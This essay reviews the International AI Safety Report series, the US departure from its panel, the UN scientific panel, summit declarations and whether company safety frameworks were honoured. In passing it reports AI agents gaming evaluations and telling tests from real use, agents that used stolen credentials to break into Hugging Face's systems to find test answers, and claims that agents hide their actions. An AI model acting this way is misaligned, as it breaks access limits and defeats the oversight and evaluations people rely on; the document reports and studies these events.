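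Bengio and colleagues gave two main reasons for the narrower scope. The first was that careful analysis is most useful where scientists understand least, which in AI means the newest capabilities. The second was that the UN had set up its own scientific panel with a broader remit, and the report and the panel should complement each other. They also quoted the Bletchley Declaration's passage on the particular risks of frontier AI, rightly, since the second edition is closer to the narrow scope of the original promise. Its sections on jobs and personal autonomy still go beyond what the Bletchley organisers had in mind.

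The narrower scope made the second edition less useful to governments with other priorities. India was about to host the next summit, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, contributed a foreword. He wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data was essential. The second edition covered these issues less than the first did.

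The writers also worked with the OECD to set out four scenarios for AI progress by 2030, from stagnation to a sharp acceleration. Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, while AI systems that speed up AI research could make it much faster. They added forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The earlier versions had mostly reported that experts disagreed about the pace. The four scenarios are more useful to a minister, although they don't settle which future is likely.

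### What the writers concluded in February 2026

The overall judgement was that capabilities had kept improving quickly but unevenly. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. The first Key Update gave a longer figure, two hours, because it counted tasks that agents completed only half the time. The same systems still failed at simple things, such as counting objects in a picture. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten did.

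The writers had more real-world evidence on several risks than before. Criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in cyber attacks, according to security analyses by AI companies. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The May 2024 interim report had found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated attacks, so this was a large change in less than two years. It remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

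The evidence on biological weapons was harder to interpret. Models could supply expert-level laboratory instructions, and several developers had added safeguards as a precaution. But an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the writers could not say how much of an obstacle these would remain.

On jobs, they found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations, such as writing. On loss of control, they judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ways, including at working autonomously. Models were also distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often than before. In October the team had described such behaviour as a finding from a few laboratory studies, but by February they warned that dangerous capabilities might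 go undetected before release.

The new edition kept the evidence dilemma but revised it slightly. In the first full report, acting too early mostly meant wasted effort. The new edition warned that early measures could be "ineffective or even harmful" and could become entrenched, which gives more weight to critics of hasty regulation.

### The United States drops out

When the second edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the final version, though he said the Americans had given feedback on earlier drafts. He did not give a reason for the refusal. The US Department of Commerce, whose nominee had held the American seat on the panel, did not respond to a request for comment.

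The published lists narrow down the date.

| Date | Document | Countries on the panel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2025 | UK government's list of members | 30, named | Abby Warren, Department of Commerce |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | 30, not named | not stated |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | 30, not named | not stated |
| 3 February 2026 | Second edition | 29, named | absent |

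The July 2025 list of Bengio's advisers and the list in the second edition contain the same countries, except that the second omits the United States. If there were still 30 countries in November, the United States was almost certainly one of them and left between 25 November 2025 and 3 February 2026. However, both Key Updates use the same sentence about the panel, which the staff may have copied without checking. Bengio's remark about feedback on drafts also suggests a late departure. It is certain only that the United States left between 4 July 2025 and 3 February 2026.

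The change was easy to miss because Bengio's office spoke at the launch of nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct only if one adds the UN, the EU and the OECD to the 29 countries. The team had used much the same phrase in October 2025, so they probably did not invent it to hide the loss. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) gives the figure of 29 nations in the abstract of the version posted for researchers later in February.

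It is not obvious what the United States refused to sign, since its nominee had no vote and could have recorded an objection. A government backed the report by nominating someone and letting its name appear, and the second edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Staying on the list would have committed the Americans to very little, and by leaving it they lost a chance to comment on future drafts.

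One possible explanation is general US policy. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) noted that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed international bodies that create frameworks for governing AI. In January 2026 the United States also left both the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The timing fits this explanation reasonably well, but a review of evidence without recommendations is hardly a governance framework, and the United States appears to have stayed on the panel for four months after the plan. The Americans may instead have objected to something in the final text. Without a statement from Washington, there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

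The practical effect on the second edition was small. The report appeared more than two weeks before the main sessions of the Delhi summit, and American researchers and companies still contributed. But it lost the backing of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, while China stayed on the panel.

### The UN's scientific panel

While Bengio's team was writing the second edition, the UN was setting up a body with a similar purpose. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by a resolution of 26 August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and their terms run until February 2029. The panel must report every year. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria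 Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel therefore has a formal mandate, a fixed term and a duty to keep publishing, none of which the Bletchley report has. The report has a longer record, a specialised writing team and a Chair who can settle arguments about the text.

The panel released its first publication on 1 July 2026, a few days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, among them the economy, human rights, culture, child safety and the environment. The panel also assessed the opportunities of AI, which Bengio's writers had always largely left out. This was roughly the division of labour they had described in February, with the UN covering AI broadly and the International AI Safety Report covering the frontier.

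There was still a good deal of overlap. The UN panel also covered advances in AI science and security, and it described what amounts to the evidence dilemma. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* called the July document the panel's first annual report, although the panel itself titled it *Preliminary Report*. The United States sent a White House adviser to the Geneva meeting, so it was still attending some international discussions of AI.

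The overlap became much greater in September 2026, when the panel presented the General Assembly with a report on AI agents and loss of control. An incident in July had prompted the report. During an internal cybersecurity test, agents running on OpenAI models used stolen or compromised credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio as arguing that three conditions for losing control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

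Seven months earlier, Bengio's other team had written in the International AI Safety Report that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The two teams defined the term differently, which makes their judgements easier to reconcile. The report counted only cases with no clear path to regaining control. The UN panel set a lower threshold, which was met when people could not reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face attack eventually stopped, so it would not meet the report's definition, but the panel argued that stopping one attack does not show that people can reliably stop the next. Even so, a policymaker who had read only the February report would have been less prepared for the events of July.

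Bengio had created the Key Updates for short, focused reports on sudden developments at the frontier, but in this case the UN panel produced the report. Because Bengio is in charge of both bodies, they can more easily share work and avoid open contradictions. But governments looking for a second opinion get one that is less independent than it appears, particularly on loss of control, about which experts disagree and Bengio has strong views.

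### The position in October 2026

By early October 2026 neither a third Key Update nor a third edition seems to have appeared. It is too soon to read much into this, because the first update of 2025 came out in mid-October and another edition on the same annual cycle would be due in about February 2027. The UK has spoken generally of "future reports", which is weaker than a commitment to a third edition.

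There is also no sign that the participants have agreed on a long-term home for the Secretariat. The UN was the most obvious candidate in January 2025, but it has since built a separate panel. The participants could merge the report into the panel's work, which would give it a secure mandate and avoid duplication, but they would risk losing the Chair's control over the text and perhaps the speed of a small team. They could also keep the report separate as a specialised companion, as the second edition proposed, but then someone would have to keep funding it, as the UK does now.

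The summits have set the team's deadlines so far. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), sixteen months after Delhi. The United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. The Swiss government has set aside about six million francs and, to save money, does not plan a meeting of heads of state and government, according to Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf*. If Bengio's team publishes again in February 2027, the report will be more than four months old when the summit opens, but if they wait for the summit, the editions will be well over a year apart.

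## Whether governments used the report

Governments asked for the report so that they would have a shared understanding of the evidence and could act on it. The UK wrote in November 2023 that the report should inform national and international policy, and the Bletchley Declaration said that the shared understanding had to keep up with the technology. Even a punctual and independent report could fail to meet these aims if ministers ignored it or if its findings were out of date by the time they read it.

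Using the report can mean that an official circulates it, a minister cites it, or a government makes a different decision because of it. Only a changed decision fulfils the purpose of the promise, and it is by far the hardest of the three to observe. The summits are the easiest place to start looking, because the team timed each edition for one of them and the governments present left written statements.

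### Seoul, May 2024

Governments welcomed the report most warmly at the AI Seoul Summit. In their closing statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU noted the publication of the interim report, looked forward to the full version, and resolved to work together on future reports about AI risk, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Noting a document commits a government to very little. China, Brazil and Ireland had nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel but did not sign the statement.

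The leaders of ten countries and the EU had gone further the day before. In an annex to their declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they said they intended to use assessments such as the report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". This is the closest any group of governments came to promising to use the report. It is a pledge about how governments would act, but it sets no date, includes no measure of whether they have kept it, and lets each government decide what is appropriate.

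The ministers also described some of the same severe risks as the interim report, such as models that help people to make biological weapons or that evade human oversight. The report probably wasn't the source of this overlap, because the Bletchley organisers had put misuse and loss of control on the agenda six months earlier. The report also came out only five days before the ministers' statement, by which time officials had presumably settled most of the wording.

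### Paris, February 2025

When the first full report appeared, the UK government predicted that its findings would inform "crucial discussions" at the Paris summit twelve days later. By then, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, France had shifted the focus from safety alone to "action", which mostly meant getting people to adopt AI. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI.

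Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, wrote for RUSI that the organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room, while talks on security threats took place in hotels around the city. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet likewise wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the summit had sidelined the report's scientists. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Campos both later commented informally on drafts of the second edition, so they are sympathetic to the report.

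Still, Bengio presented the report at events separate from the leaders' meeting, which fits their account. He spoke at the ENS, a Paris university, four days before the leaders' summit opened, according to The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). On the summit's second day he presented the report again at a conference that Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, had organised with Microsoft and other partners.

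The New Zealand computer scientist Alistair Knott pointed out in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report* that the closing statement did not refer to the report. In *The Paris Summit*, Torchio (2025) counted 60 signatories. The United States and the UK refused to sign. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, so did several other countries from the Bletchley process.

Britain objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The United States had nearly the opposite objection, and The Times reported that it had insisted on a text that did not mention existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Many people also suspected that the Americans disliked the language on diversity. None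 of these objections was about the report itself, so the refusals are poor evidence of what either government thought of it.

Less than nine months earlier, France and the United States had both signed the Seoul annex on using such assessments. A change of president partly explains the American shift, but France had the same president throughout.

### Delhi, February 2026

The second edition had a more prominent place than the first in the summit programme, this time in Delhi, but fared no better in the final text. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, had written in a foreword that the summit would showcase the report, and the report did get a session. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, Bengio appeared with Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, and Adam Beaumont, the director of AISI.

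Teo argued that safety makes adoption possible, much as strict aviation standards let Singapore thrive as an air hub without building aircraft. She also described a Singaporean law that requires platforms to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone notifies them. The report covers this risk, and Teo was speaking at a session about the report. But her reported remarks don't suggest that the report led to the law, and Singapore could easily have passed the law without it.

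The declaration has 92 endorsers, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026): 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. They include China, the UK and the United States, although the United States had just declined to back the report's second edition. The participants named about ten charters, platforms and playbooks connected with the summit's own themes but did not mention the report. They promised to foster "shared understanding" of how AI could be made to serve humanity, whereas at Bletchley the phrase had referred to risks. On security, they noted that a deeper understanding remained important, and they recognised voluntary industry-led measures, technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks.

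The participants also left out the UN's new scientific panel, as DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) noted, so the omission was not necessarily a judgement on Bengio's work. The hosts had other priorities. Brookings (2026) saw a shift from safety towards the spread of AI and economic development. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, compared the event to a trade fair and quoted Michael Kratsios, a White House official: "We totally reject global governance of AI."

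| | What the final texts contain about the report | Where people discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers note the interim report; leaders intend to use such assessments | Presented at the summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing | A back room, a university and a partner's conference |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | A session with a minister and the head of AISI |

Before the Delhi summit, Bengio said in an interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, that he foresaw no treaties, but that coordination can be informal and such meetings help it happen. If he is right, the final statements understate the report's effect, since private conversations leave no public record. His point is reasonable, but the lack of a record also makes it very hard to check.

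### Circulation, citation and influence

Outside the summits, most known uses of the report consisted of passing it on. Kyle sent the first full report to a House of Commons committee. Australia's industry department has a web page, updated in June 2026, that summarises the findings and names the Australian panel member, Liming Zhu. The department went slightly further than the report by concluding that developers, researchers and policymakers needed to adopt appropriate risk management practices, but it announced no decision.

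In his foreword to the second edition, the Indian technology minister wrote that the report was meant to help people shape national strategies, but this only expresses a hope that it would be used. The UN panel's July 2026 report is a better example of ideas spreading, since it repeats the evidence dilemma almost exactly. However, Bengio co-chairs the panel and could have brought the idea himself.

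Governments may well have cited the report more often than these examples show. Finding out how often would take a systematic search of laws, regulators' guidance, parliamentary reports and national strategies in some thirty countries. Even then, a citation would show only that an official knew of the report, since officials often decide first and look for respectable references afterwards.

Better evidence would be a government document that cites a particular finding as the reason for a decision, or drafts of a policy from before and after the report appeared. Testimony from the officials who made the decision would also help, especially if they could say what they would have done without the report. No such evidence was available in October 2026. The report may have influenced government decisions, but this remains unproven.

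Some governments also needed the report more than others. The UK could learn much of the same from AISI, which tests frontier models before and after release. Countries with few specialists of their own would gain more, so the report is most likely to influence them. But Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Perrigo interviewed in Delhi, pointed out that companies build frontier AI in the United States, to a lesser extent in China, and basically nowhere else. The governments most likely to learn from the report therefore have the least power over the developers it describes. They can still decide how their own hospitals, schools and banks use AI and how to prepare for attacks, which the report also covers.

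Bengio himself gave the report little credit for making government action more likely. In September 2026 he attributed the change to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face and to warnings from people inside the industry, according to Digi24's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că reglementarea AI se apropie de un punct*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article. He compared the moment to early 2020, when governments acted quickly once they realised that COVID threatened the public.

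Around the same time, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build an "honest" AI that would guard against rogue agents. Both governments evidently take his concerns seriously, but it is much less clear that they got them from the report, since he has raised them publicly for years. The money also gives Bengio, as the report's Chair, a stake in one response to a risk that the report assesses.

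### Whether the findings kept up

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks. By May 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, put that length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

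The gap is smaller than it looks, because METR's figure is a 50% time horizon, which requires much less reliability. A fairer comparison is with the first Key Update, which reported about two hours on the same measure in October 2025. The best result has grown several times over in the roughly seven months since then. The exact multiple is uncertain because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours.

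The report's general conclusion that capabilities were improving quickly remained accurate, but its estimate that AI could do half-hour tasks was soon out of date. A ministry that planned around that estimate would have badly underestimated AI capabilities by the summer.

The findings on loss of control held up only in part. After July, the judgement about current systems looked too reassuring, at least by the UN panel's lower threshold. But the February edition had also warned that models were increasingly finding loopholes in evaluations, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying to do roughly that. A careful reader would have known that this sort of behaviour was becoming more common, but would not have expected it to reach another company's systems within five months.

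By September the UN panel was making a stronger claim, quoted in Hindustan Times, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Governments that relied only on the Bletchley series had nothing published since February.

More frequent updates would help with only part of this. When the UN panel published its preliminary report in July, Bengio said that capabilities were outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, according to Xinhua. A report that is two months more recent makes little difference to a law that takes two years to pass. It would matter more to a regulator or safety institute that can change its tests within weeks.

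### Criticisms and replies

The simplest complaint is about length. According to a summit report from AI for Good, a programme of the UN's telecommunications agency, a former Chinese ambassador to the UK responded to the first full report with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The second edition is shorter and opens with a one-page summary of key developments, which addresses at least some of the complaint.

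Critics have also objected to the report's tone. The Irish panel member found the interim report too negative, and AI for Good thought the first full report out of step with the "more pragmatic" approach in Paris, which preferred tools to rules. Other scientists want stronger warnings than the report's measured style provides. In September 2026, in a letter that was not about the report, 42 foreign members of the Royal Society told the society's president that the pace of AI was an emergency and that by the time the public could see the danger, it might be too late to act.

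In Delhi, Bengio explained the report's restraint by saying that scientists should avoid any statement that might turn out to be wrong, above all when governments could base decisions on it. This caution protects the report's credibility and probably made it easier for so many governments to lend their names to it. But it also means the report will tend to be late in covering anything that moves from theory to practice within a few months, as loss of control arguably did.

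People have complained whenever the report's scope changed. The first full report's breadth stretched the "narrowly defined" brief, and the second edition dropped bias, copyright and the environment. Sceptics of the industry's calls for a slowdown argue that existential fears distract people from present problems such as copyright and human rights, and the narrower edition gives them more reason to say so. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report, replied in Delhi that it covers more than catastrophes. She pointed to its work on systemic risks, such as manipulation and job losses, which may each look manageable but together are "not healthy for democracy". Her point is fair, but the subjects the team removed are still missing.

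The list of contributors partly supports the complaint that the UK and a small circle of experts run the report. Nearly all the second edition's writers work in Europe or North America. The main exception is Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing-based Concordia AI. The people who checked the text are more varied. The senior advisers and reviewers include professors from Brazil, Chile and China and civil society groups from Kenya, India and elsewhere, and governments on every inhabited continent nominated members of the panel.

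Knott's criticism is more fundamental. He thought the first full report was very good on the science and the politics around it, but he wanted concrete advice on regulation. The writers observed that evaluators need expertise, resources and access to information, and he answered, "Okay, so ask for these things!" He wanted them to recommend new transparency laws, better-trained enforcement staff and more money for existing agencies. He added, half joking, that without such advice it was perhaps no surprise that the Paris statement ignored the report.

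The formal reply is that the governments themselves had ruled out recommendations. Nelson gave a better one: policymakers lack the basic information for good decisions, and the report tries to establish "a ground truth as a global community about the risks". People who disagree about regulation can still use the same evidence, but they might stop trusting the report's writers if the writers also campaigned for particular laws.

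Knott's explanation of Paris is also doubtful. The French organisers wanted to talk about investment, and the American delegation was hostile to burdensome regulation, so a list of proposed laws would almost certainly have made the report less welcome. His complaint is stronger about governments that already want to act. They can learn from the report that outside evaluators have too little access to models, but they have to work out for themselves which law would fix it.

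The report could help governments without recommending anything, by setting out the main regulatory options and the evidence on how well each works. The second edition partly does this. About a third of it covers risk management, and each section lists the main challenges for policymakers. But there is little evidence on what works, partly because most risk management in the industry is still voluntary and few governments have tried anything else.

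## What became of the promises to change conduct

A list of remembered examples will contain too many broken promises, because they usually get more news coverage than kept ones. The best-known example is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It fits an account of the AI summits in which governments got their report and nobody behaved any differently.

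Choosing the promises before looking up the results is a fairer test. Governments and companies set out their main promises about conduct in four texts: the Bletchley Declaration, the Bletchley statement on safety testing, the companies' commitments at Seoul and the ministers' statement at Seoul. These contain seven promises distinct enough to follow separately. In the table, "partly kept" means some parties did what they promised, or the parties did some of it. "Too vague to judge" means the wording fits almost any outcome, or outsiders cannot see whether the parties complied.

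| Promise | Made by | Deadline | Position in early October 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build public capacity to test models (Bletchley) | Governments: ten countries and the EU | None | At least four had institutes by May 2024 | Partly kept |
| Test new models before and after release (Bletchley) | The same governments and ten companies | None | Governments test some companies' models before release, by agreement | Partly kept |
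| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Companies: 16, later 20 | Paris summit, 10 February 2025 | 12 of the 20 had published by December 2025 | Partly kept |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk (Seoul) | The same companies | Paris summit | Nine had capability thresholds, often in subjective terms | Partly kept |
| Propose shared risk thresholds (Seoul) | Governments: 27 countries and the EU | Before Paris, as an "ambition" | Companies still used their own in December 2025 | Too vague to judge |
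| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the thresholds (Seoul) | The same companies | None | Some restricted releases; four leading developers weakened their pause pledges | Too vague to judge |
| Build risk-based national policies (Bletchley) | Governments: 28 countries and the EU | None | Binding law in the EU and some US states | Too vague to judge |

None of the seven promises can be called simply "kept" or "broken", largely because the many parties to each one behaved differently. The claim that conduct pledges failed is therefore too strong, although much of the evidence in their favour comes from the companies themselves.

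### Testing models before and after release

The statement on testing came out of a smaller session at Bletchley on 2 November 2023. Ten countries (not including China), the EU and ten companies took part, counting Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind as two companies. In a UK government press release the same day, Sunak called the result a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models before and after release.

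The UK government's record of the session is more cautious. It says the participants "acknowledged" that rigorously assessing the risks of new models before and after deployment was critical. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate the models built in their countries. No company committed to handing over a model by a certain date, and the participants did not settle what would happen if a model did badly in a test. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

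Governments were a little more specific about their own work. They planned to invest in public capacity for testing, "depending on their circumstances", to share results with other countries where a model would be used, and to develop common standards "in due course". The UK had already launched AISI, whose first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. By May 2024 the United States, Japan and Singapore had founded institutes too, according to the UK government, so at least four of the eleven parties had acted within seven months.

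The institutes then needed access to the models. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). But the magazine cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given AISI this access. The published statement contains no such agreement, so either the companies agreed privately or reporters read too much into the statement. This ambiguity makes it difficult to hold the companies to the promise, even by public criticism.

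Access improved later. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after their release, and AISI now also tests frontier models at both stages. These arrangements are changes in conduct and the best evidence that the Bletchley session had an effect. They remain voluntary and cover only the companies that are willing.

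For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. One group of indicators covers risk assessment, including tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in this group, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and Mistral an F. All six had attended the Bletchley session.

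These grades should be treated with some caution because the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. Two of the seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, have also advised on the International AI Safety Report. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, since their customers can add the safety controls they need. That is fair for some of the indicators, but it does not explain a failing grade for risk assessment, because a developer can test an open-weight model, like any other, before releasing it.

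### Publishing a safety framework

Companies made firmer promises at Seoul. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, South Korea's Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy kept in an archive of AI policy documents, contains eight commitments on managing severe risks, being accountable for managing them and being open with outsiders. The companies say they "undertake" to do things or "will" do them, whereas the participants at Bletchley had mostly acknowledged and planned.

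To show that it was meeting the commitments, each company also promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. This was a promise to deliver a document, much like the promise of the State of the Science report, whereas obeying the framework afterwards is a matter of conduct.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, the UK government added four companies to the list of signatories, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

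The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies as the deadline passed. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment by the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The grades reflect one critical group's judgement.

More companies published frameworks later. In an early version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI had only a draft and Nvidia had nothing. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, including xAI's and Nvidia's. Ten of the twelve companies were among the original sixteen.

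According to METR, six of the remaining eight signatories had published nothing ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM had published a summary of its existing AI governance but no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese signatories. In mid-2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute.

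Some of the eight have a partial excuse. The commitments apply only to frontier models, so a company that had stopped building them could argue that it had nothing to report. This argument is weaker for Zhipu and Mistral, which the institute counts among the world's leading developers.

The deadline still seems to have had some effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's in September 2023, before or around the time of the Seoul summit, so the summit had little to do with those. But the second Key Update reported that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025. Naver, G42 and Cohere, which are much smaller than the American leaders, all produced one. The promise at Seoul is the most plausible reason that several companies published when they did.

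The result complicates the division between pledges to deliver something and pledges to change conduct. The companies' pledge was easy to check, since it required a specific document by a set date, yet two in five of them failed to keep it. Bengio's team, by contrast, had missed its own target for the first full report by only four weeks.

### Thresholds for intolerable risk

The companies at Seoul also agreed on what the frameworks should contain. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how it had chosen those thresholds, and give specific examples. The companies also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

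Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR examined had capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company adds protections. The Seoul text also allows other kinds of thresholds, such as estimates of risk, so the number that complied could be slightly higher. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model at that level. A model reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development.

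This is much more concrete than a general promise to be careful, but two evaluators could see the same test results and disagree about whether the help was "meaningful". Anthropic had this problem with its own thresholds, as it explained when it rewrote its policy (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

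*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, drew the criteria from established practice in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a reason and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores. The median total was 18%. Anthropic had the highest, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

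All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. The researchers also found that most companies left themselves discretion over the largest decisions, including pausing development, by writing that they "may consider" a step or would take it "as appropriate". Governments had also used "as appropriate" to hedge parts of the Bletchley Declaration.

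The median score of 18% rates what companies had written down against criteria stricter than the Seoul text, so it is not the share of promises they kept. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and what companies do may be better or worse than what they write. A more telling figure is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Since some competitor already follows each of those practices, companies can't easily say that a framework scoring three times the median is impossible.

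In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU had planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the plan as a first step towards global standards. China attended the meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024).

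Ministers had therefore promised only that they intended to develop proposals. One unpublished discussion paper would have satisfied the wording, and officials may well have exchanged several. But there were still no common thresholds by December 2025. Companies used different scales and covered different dangers. For example, Google DeepMind had thresholds for harmful manipulation, while Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The verdict is "too vague to judge", although a minister who had hoped for one international standard would have been disappointed.

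### Whether companies obeyed their frameworks

In the strictest sentence of the Seoul commitments, companies promise, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. By December 2025, nine frameworks included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development.

The promise not to deploy has two weaknesses. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own model has crossed them. The companies also wrote, near the top of the text, that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve, provided they publish their reasons. The promise is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that this provision lets it revise even that promise.

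There is some evidence that frameworks have changed companies' behaviour. To comply with its own policy, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It activated these stricter safeguards in May 2025 for the models that needed them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions with new models that year. In the first half of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, companies judged some models too consequential to release without robust restrictions.

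Most of this evidence concerns safeguards that let a company go ahead with a release. These safeguards count in the companies' favour, because they cost money and are what the companies committed to in the ordinary case. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do if it had a valuable model and no adequate safeguard.

Outsiders also have to rely heavily on what companies disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, examined eight earlier commitments that companies had made to the American government in 2023. It scored 16 companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric based on those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

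A zero in the study does not show whether a company has weak security or has good security and keeps quiet about it. At Seoul, companies promised to be transparent about how they were carrying out their commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information. That promise should make silence less common, but the exceptions are broad enough to allow much of it.

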